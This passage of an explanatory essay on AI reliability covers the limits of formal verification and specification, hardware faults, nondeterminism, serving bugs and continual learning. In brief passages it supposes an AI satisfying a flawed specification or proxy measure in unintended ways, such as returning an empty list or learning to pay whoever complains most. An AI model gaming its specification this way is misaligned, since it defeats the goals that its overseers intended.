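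Andrew Dickson made the fullest case against extending proof in this way in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that proofs concern symbols, so engineers can at best prove things about rough approximations of the physical world. He thought that for the threats that matter most, such as engineered diseases, nobody has good enough models or could collect enough data about the starting conditions. Checking a proof file also isn't enough to confirm a guarantee about a machine, because someone has to keep inspecting the machine to make sure it still matches its description.

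Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this. They write that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that must come from observation. They reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also propose that the system check its assumptions while it runs and switch to a simpler backup when one fails. For example, the warehouse robot could stop if it detected someone running.

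They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, an accurate model of the world must be possible. This is less convincing, because the AI's own model might be accurate but too complicated for anyone to audit, and an AI with a poor model could still do a lot of damage.

Dickson's argument is strong against guarantees about biology or society, but weaker against guarantees about machines in controlled environments, where engineers already rely on approximate models with safety margins. Worden thinks AI's unforeseen consequences affect the social world as much as the physical one. A world model would then also have to cover people's relationships and beliefs, and no one has anything close to an audited model of those.

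### Goals that nobody can write down exactly

Even with a perfect world model, engineers would still have to specify what they want. Keles compares software to a car. A database is like the engine, which has a precise job, while a user interface is like a seat, which only has to feel right. Engineers can prove particular facts about a seat, such as its strength, but not that it is comfortable.

Size is a problem even where exact statements are possible. Marron notes that a full formal specification is often as large and complex as the program itself, so it can contain just as many mistakes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), whose employer sells verification, say in *The proof is in the spec* that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce. In one case they discuss, Claude turned some of Anthropic's code into formal statements and produced 16 sets of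 fixes from a couple of short prompts. They write that this was a very effective way to find bugs but didn't show whether the code was correct.

A gap in the specification becomes more dangerous as AI becomes more capable. If engineers require a sorting program's output to be in order but forget to require that it contain the same items as the input, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification. That program is also the easiest to prove correct, so an AI searching for a program with a proof may well find it first. The same problem arises when engineers replace a vague goal, such as avoiding harm, with something they can measure. The measure may track harm well until a powerful system starts looking for ways to satisfy it.

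Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to find cases where two proposed specifications disagree. For sorting, it could show the engineers that an empty list passes one version and fails the other, which would help them spot the omission. The researchers also recommend rules that are stricter than necessary but easy to state. A ban on refunds above $300 would block a few legitimate ones, but nobody would have to define a fair refund to enforce it.

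Sometimes the safety of a whole system is easier to define than the correctness of its parts. Engineers can't write down exactly what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image, but they can specify that a car must not hit one. To prove that the car meets this rule, they still have to assume something about how often its neural network fails to detect a pedestrian.

### Proofs about the network itself

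Proving directly that the network detects every pedestrian would be better, but it is much harder than verifying ordinary code. Many networks are built from simple units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once we know which units pass their number on, the rest of the proof is easy algebra, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, a number with 91 digits.

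In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of networks of this size, which gave steering advice to prevent collisions between aircraft. Their method, Reluplex, ruled out most patterns without examining them one by one, but some checks still did not finish within the researchers' time limit. They also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method can solve every case quickly as networks grow.

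Later methods work on much larger image classifiers, but they mostly prove that tiny changes to one particular picture won't change the classifier's answer. Such a proof doesn't cover new pictures. Leading language models are far larger than these classifiers, and the properties people care about, such as truthfulness, have no exact definition in terms of the models' numerical inputs and outputs.

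If Dalrymple and colleagues can check what a network produces, they don't need proofs about the network itself. Tegmark and Omohundro propose replacing networks with ordinary code, which AI would extract from what the networks had learned. This could work for a skill that follows compact rules, such as arithmetic, but there may be no such rules for recognising a pedestrian.

### Work with and without a proof

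An AGI could do some valuable jobs and prove that all of its work meets the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating software from C to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. If an airline wanted to translate its old refund software this way, the old program could serve as most of the specification, because the new one must give the same result for every permitted input. The AGI would write the new program and the proof, and the airline could rely on them even if 99 out of 100 of the AGI's attempts failed. The new program would also reproduce any mistakes in the old refund rules, so the proof couldn't show that those rules were good.

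Suppose a customer missed a flight because her father was dying, and writes to ask for an exception to the rules. Nobody can state formally what a fair answer would be, and the agent can't prove that her letter is true. A verified payment program can ensure that she never receives more than 300 dollars, whatever the agent decides, but whether the agent decides well depends on its own reliability. The same is true of most work that involves judging what people need.

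## Can reliable operation be sustained?

A proof about a payment program will still hold in ten years, but the AI agent that relies on the program may not work as well by then. Chips wear out, engineers change the software around the model, the text it learned from becomes outdated, and its operator has to keep paying for electricity. Engineers have good remedies for failures that stop a system, but faults that make its answers slightly worse while it keeps running are harder to deal with.

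### When chips stop

Training is especially vulnerable to hardware failures because thousands of chips work in step, each waiting for the others' results. In ordinary training, a single failure therefore stops the whole cluster. If each chip fails on average once every five years, a cluster of 100,000 chips has a failure about every 26 minutes.

Engineers therefore use checkpointing, which means saving the state of the training at regular intervals and restarting from the last save. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely loses work. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* estimates the share of time lost as

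c/t + t/(2M)

where c is the time it takes to save, t is the time between saves and M is the average time between failures. The second term assumes that a failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves. The loss is smallest when t = √(2cM). If saving takes 2.5 seconds and the cluster fails every 26 minutes, the engineers should save about every 90 seconds, and they will lose just under 6% of their time.

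The formula leaves out the time needed to restart, which can matter more. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's experience with clusters of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. At 100,000 GPUs, Meta expected a failure every 18 minutes and needed up to 10 minutes to restart, which left only 44% of the time for training. Meta's solution divides the cluster into groups that each hold a complete copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group stops, and the group catches up later. This cut the delay to three minutes and raised useful training time to 80%. Meta found no significant harm to the model's quality, but tested this with only 256 GPUs.

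Developers have coped well with failures at smaller scales. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of them. Automatic systems handled nearly all the interruptions, and only three needed significant manual work. Google went further with *Gemini 2.5* (2025), whose training continued at about 97% of normal speed while a failed group of chips recovered.

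| Training run | Scale | Useful share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,000 GPUs | Over 90% |
| Later Meta job | 32,000 GPUs | 95% to 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Several groups of 8,960 chips | About 93% |
| Meta, ordinary method | 100,000 GPUs | 44% |
| Meta, new method | 100,000 GPUs | 80% |

The companies don't measure useful time in quite the same way, so small differences in the table mean little.

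Epoch AI calculates that checkpointing to ordinary storage would become unworkable only at about 70 million GPUs, and that keeping copies in other chips' memory would raise that limit. Judging by Meta's 44% figure, restarts probably become a serious problem much sooner, but Meta's repair supports Epoch AI's conclusion that failures won't stop developers from building larger clusters. Copies in memory don't protect against a fire or power cut that hits the whole site, so developers still need copies elsewhere.

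These crashes make training slower and more expensive, but they don't make the finished model less dependable. They are also easier to handle once the model is in service, because one customer's request rarely depends on another's, and the software can send an affected request to a different server.

### When chips miscalculate

A chip can also keep running while making arithmetic errors. Engineers call this silent data corruption because the chip returns an ordinary-looking number and reports no error. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) explains that a single wrong value carries into every later training step, because each step builds on the one before.

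Meta attributed 37 interruptions in its 32,000-GPU job to silent corruption or similar numerical faults and traced them to seven machines. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. While training Gemini 2.5, Google repeated about 0.25% of steps because it suspected corruption, and 6% of those repeats, or about one in every 6,700 training steps, confirmed a hardware fault.

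Inspecting chips before use misses many faults. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of defective devices. Some chips made mistakes only with particular numbers, and the rarest fault appeared about once in 100 million repeats of the same work. Only a quarter of the faults showed up in tests before the chips entered service, while 40% appeared about a year later, probably because of electrical wear.

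Another ByteDance team checks the arithmetic during training. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, use a property of matrices, the tables of numbers that networks multiply. If **1** is a column of ones, then

(AB)**1** = A(B**1**)

The left side multiplies A by B and adds up each row of the result. The right side gets the same totals with a much shorter calculation. Small differences are normal because chips round their results, so the system records any suspicious ones and repeats those calculations when the chip is otherwise idle.

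Over 35 million GPU-hours, the system detected 18 incidents on 13 GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Most of the 18 incidents set off no alarm in the training software. Other methods later found only one incident that the system had missed, though there may be an unknown number of errors that no method detected.

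Silent corruption can make the finished model less reliable as well as increase the cost of training it. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* cites experiments in which faulty chips distorted a model's weights without visible signs during training. Tests of the finished model would reveal a large loss of ability, but a developer could easily miss damage that affects only rare cases.

### The same request, different answers

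Even on healthy chips, a model set to always choose the most likely next word can give different answers to the same request.

The variation begins with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of additions can still change the result slightly. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may then differ.

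Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, attributes the changes in the order of additions to batch size. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and it divides up the additions differently for batches of different sizes. The answer one person gets can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Many engineers had assumed that the order changed because parts of a chip finish their work at unpredictable times.

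The lab asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, with random sampling turned off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 said he was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". When the lab made the software add numbers in the same order however many requests it processed together, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the repeatable version took 42 seconds instead of 26.

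LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the makers of SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running models, adopted the idea. Gond, Kamath and colleagues object in *LLM-42* that this approach slows down all requests, including those that nobody needs to repeat exactly.

A repeatable system can still be unreliable. It could give the same wrong answer every time, and a customer who changes one word might still get a different decision. Repeatability mainly helps engineers find faults. Zheng and colleagues made training repeatable with almost no loss of speed, and they locate defective GPUs by having two groups of chips do identical work and looking for the first difference. Thinking Machines Lab found that small numerical differences between the software that trains a model and the software that runs it could make reinforcement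 learning collapse. Making the two match exactly prevented this, as did a statistical correction.

### A good model, badly served

Faults in the software that runs a model can make its answers worse, even though the model's weights don't wear out. In August 2025, users began complaining that Claude had deteriorated. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the problem to three bugs. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but after engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, it affected 16% in the worst hour. Another bug occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word.

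Anthropic introduced the first bug on 5 August and didn't correct it until 4 September. Its evaluations missed the problems users were noticing, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The bugs also produced different symptoms on different types of chip, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The software usually sent a user's later messages to the same server, so the misrouting tended to affect the same people repeatedly, and the low average error rate understated how often they had problems.

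Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company had reduced the default amount of reasoning, told the model to write less, and introduced a bug that, after a long pause, kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning. Human and automated reviews missed the bug, and the company took more than a week to find its cause. When Anthropic later gave its models the faulty code and enough context, Opus 4.7 found the bug but the older Opus 4.6 didn't. More capable models could therefore help engineers maintain the systems those models run in.

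### Technical debt

The bug that discarded likely words came from an older, deeper fault that a workaround had been hiding. Anthropic's engineers had added the workaround in December 2024 to deal with a related fault, and they exposed the deeper one when they removed it the following August, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

Programmers call this kind of problem technical debt. A shortcut saves time now but makes later changes slower and riskier. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google argued that systems that learn from data accumulate more of it than ordinary software. The learning code is usually a small part of such a system. Most of the rest collects, checks and moves data, and monitors the results.

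Sculley and colleagues summed up one source of the debt as "changing anything changes everything". A model combines all its inputs, so altering one can change the rest of its behaviour. If an airline reformats its fare table, for example, its refund agent might start treating unrelated requests differently. Debt also builds up when other teams use a model's output without its engineers knowing. If the fraud department starts using the agent's decisions as a warning sign, an improvement to the agent could make honest customers look suspicious.

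Lin and Zhang divide an AI system into 11 layers, from hardware and power through data and models to agents, and warn that faults spread between them. A company could assign each layer to a different team and still have nobody responsible for the connections between layers.

### Old knowledge and new learning

A model's built-in knowledge stops where its training text ends. The refund agent may know last year's compensation law and apply it confidently to this year's flights. Giving the agent access to the current rules solves much of this, as long as somebody keeps them up to date. This helps less when the work itself changes, such as when fraudsters invent a trick that appears in no document.

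Developers could train the model further, but at the risk of catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this effect in 1989 with a small network that learned to add one to other numbers. When they taught it to add two, it quickly lost its ability to add one.

A network with only two weights shows how this happens. For an input (x₁, x₂), it outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It has learned to output 2 for the input (1, 1), using w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. A developer then trains it to output 3 for (1, 0). Because the second input is zero, w₂ has no effect on the error, so training changes only w₁, raising it to 3. The network now gives the correct output for (1, 0) but outputs 4 for (1, 1). Training on both examples together would find w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, which give the correct output for both.

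Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples with new ones, though this takes more computation and requires them to keep the old data. They can also limit how much training changes the weights that matter most for existing skills. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than training a model to imitate new examples, because it changed the model's behaviour less.

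Continual learning, in which a system keeps learning during use without losing old skills, was still unsolved in 2026. The Transcript Desk called it "one of the big unsolved problems in AI" when introducing its interview with OpenAI's Yann Dubois. Developers mostly leave a model's weights unchanged during use and instead give agents long prompts, searchable documents and notes from earlier sessions. Dario Amodei thinks this might be enough, while Richard Sutton wants agents that keep updating themselves.

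An agent that learns from its users can also learn the wrong things. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its launch in 2016, after users taught it to post abuse. A refund agent that treated complaints as evidence of its mistakes could gradually learn to pay whoever complained most. Fixed weights protect against this and keep earlier test results useful. A company with its own copy of the weights can keep a model unchanged for years, but one that rents access has to switch when the developer retires the model.

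### The price of fewer failures

Most ways of making an AI system more reliable need extra computation. The system can reason for longer, try again, or have other models check the result. The amount of extra computation depends mainly on whether somebody can recognise a right answer.

With a perfect checker and independent attempts, retrying adds little work. If each attempt succeeds 90% of the time, each extra attempt allowed cuts the failure rate tenfold, from 10% to 1% to 0.1% and so on. The system stops at the first success, so it needs only about 1.1 attempts per task on average.

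Repeated attempts help less on real tasks, where some problems are much harder than others. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues had a model try to fix real software bugs and used tests to recognise successful repairs. It fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. If every attempt had independently had a 15.9% chance of success, whatever the bug, 18 attempts at each would have been enough to fix 95% of them. The model had almost no chance of fixing some of the bugs, so most of the extra attempts were wasted.

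Without a checker, reducing failures can require a very large increase in computation. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 on its original puzzles in two configurations. The larger one used about 172 times as much computation and raised the score from 75.7% to 87.5%, which roughly halved the failures. If each further halving required the same 172-fold increase, three more would multiply the computation by about five million and still leave a failure rate of about 1.6%.

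A year later, a better model, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 90.5% in ARC Prize's testing at about 12 dollars a puzzle, compared with an estimated 4,500 dollars for the larger o3 configuration. This supports the argument from training, at least for puzzles with definite answers. It doesn't show that the cost of reaching 99% will fall as quickly, because all these scores are well below that level.

Companies already trade reliability against delay and cost. Anthropic reduced Claude Code's default reasoning effort because long pauses made the program seem frozen. The change slightly lowered the quality of the work in Anthropic's own tests. Users disliked the result, and Anthropic reversed the change after about a month.

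Xing and Lin propose checking more when the stakes are higher, which would limit the cost. If an airline runs every refund request five times, it pays for five times as much computation. If it runs only the riskiest 10% five times, it pays for 1.4 times as much. The saving depends on recognising the risky requests, so it is smaller if the agent is often confidently wrong. Xing and Lin also propose removing unnecessary parts of a model and running heavy work when clean electricity is plentiful.

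Running the agents also takes people's time. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026, its median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices. Even so, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

### Electricity, money and neighbours

*AI progress and recommendations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 40-fold a year. But lower prices have greatly increased demand. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work, yet the industry still expanded its computing capacity.

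Spending has grown too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's total, and projected that they would use about 945 by 2030. AI accounts for only part of both figures.

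The load can also change suddenly. While training Llama 3, Meta found that tens of thousands of GPUs starting or stopping together could instantly change its power demand by tens of megawatts. Grid operators have to plan for these swings as well as for total demand.

Local residents' objections to data centres include noise, water use and higher electricity bills. Data Center Watch, an American research project, counted $64 billion worth of US projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed by March 2025. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre.

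Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examines power, chip manufacturing, data and communication delays as possible limits on scaling. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds construction time and investors' doubts about returns. These limits could delay more capable models, but they would not make models already in use less dependable. If reliability depends on further training, though, slower scaling would also delay the next tenfold reduction in the failure rate.

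Scarcity would affect existing systems if companies saved computation by shortening the model's reasoning or running fewer checks. The airline might then stop getting a second opinion on the refund agent's difficult cases, but it would have no reason to remove the separate program that blocks payments above 300 dollars, because that program uses almost no computation.
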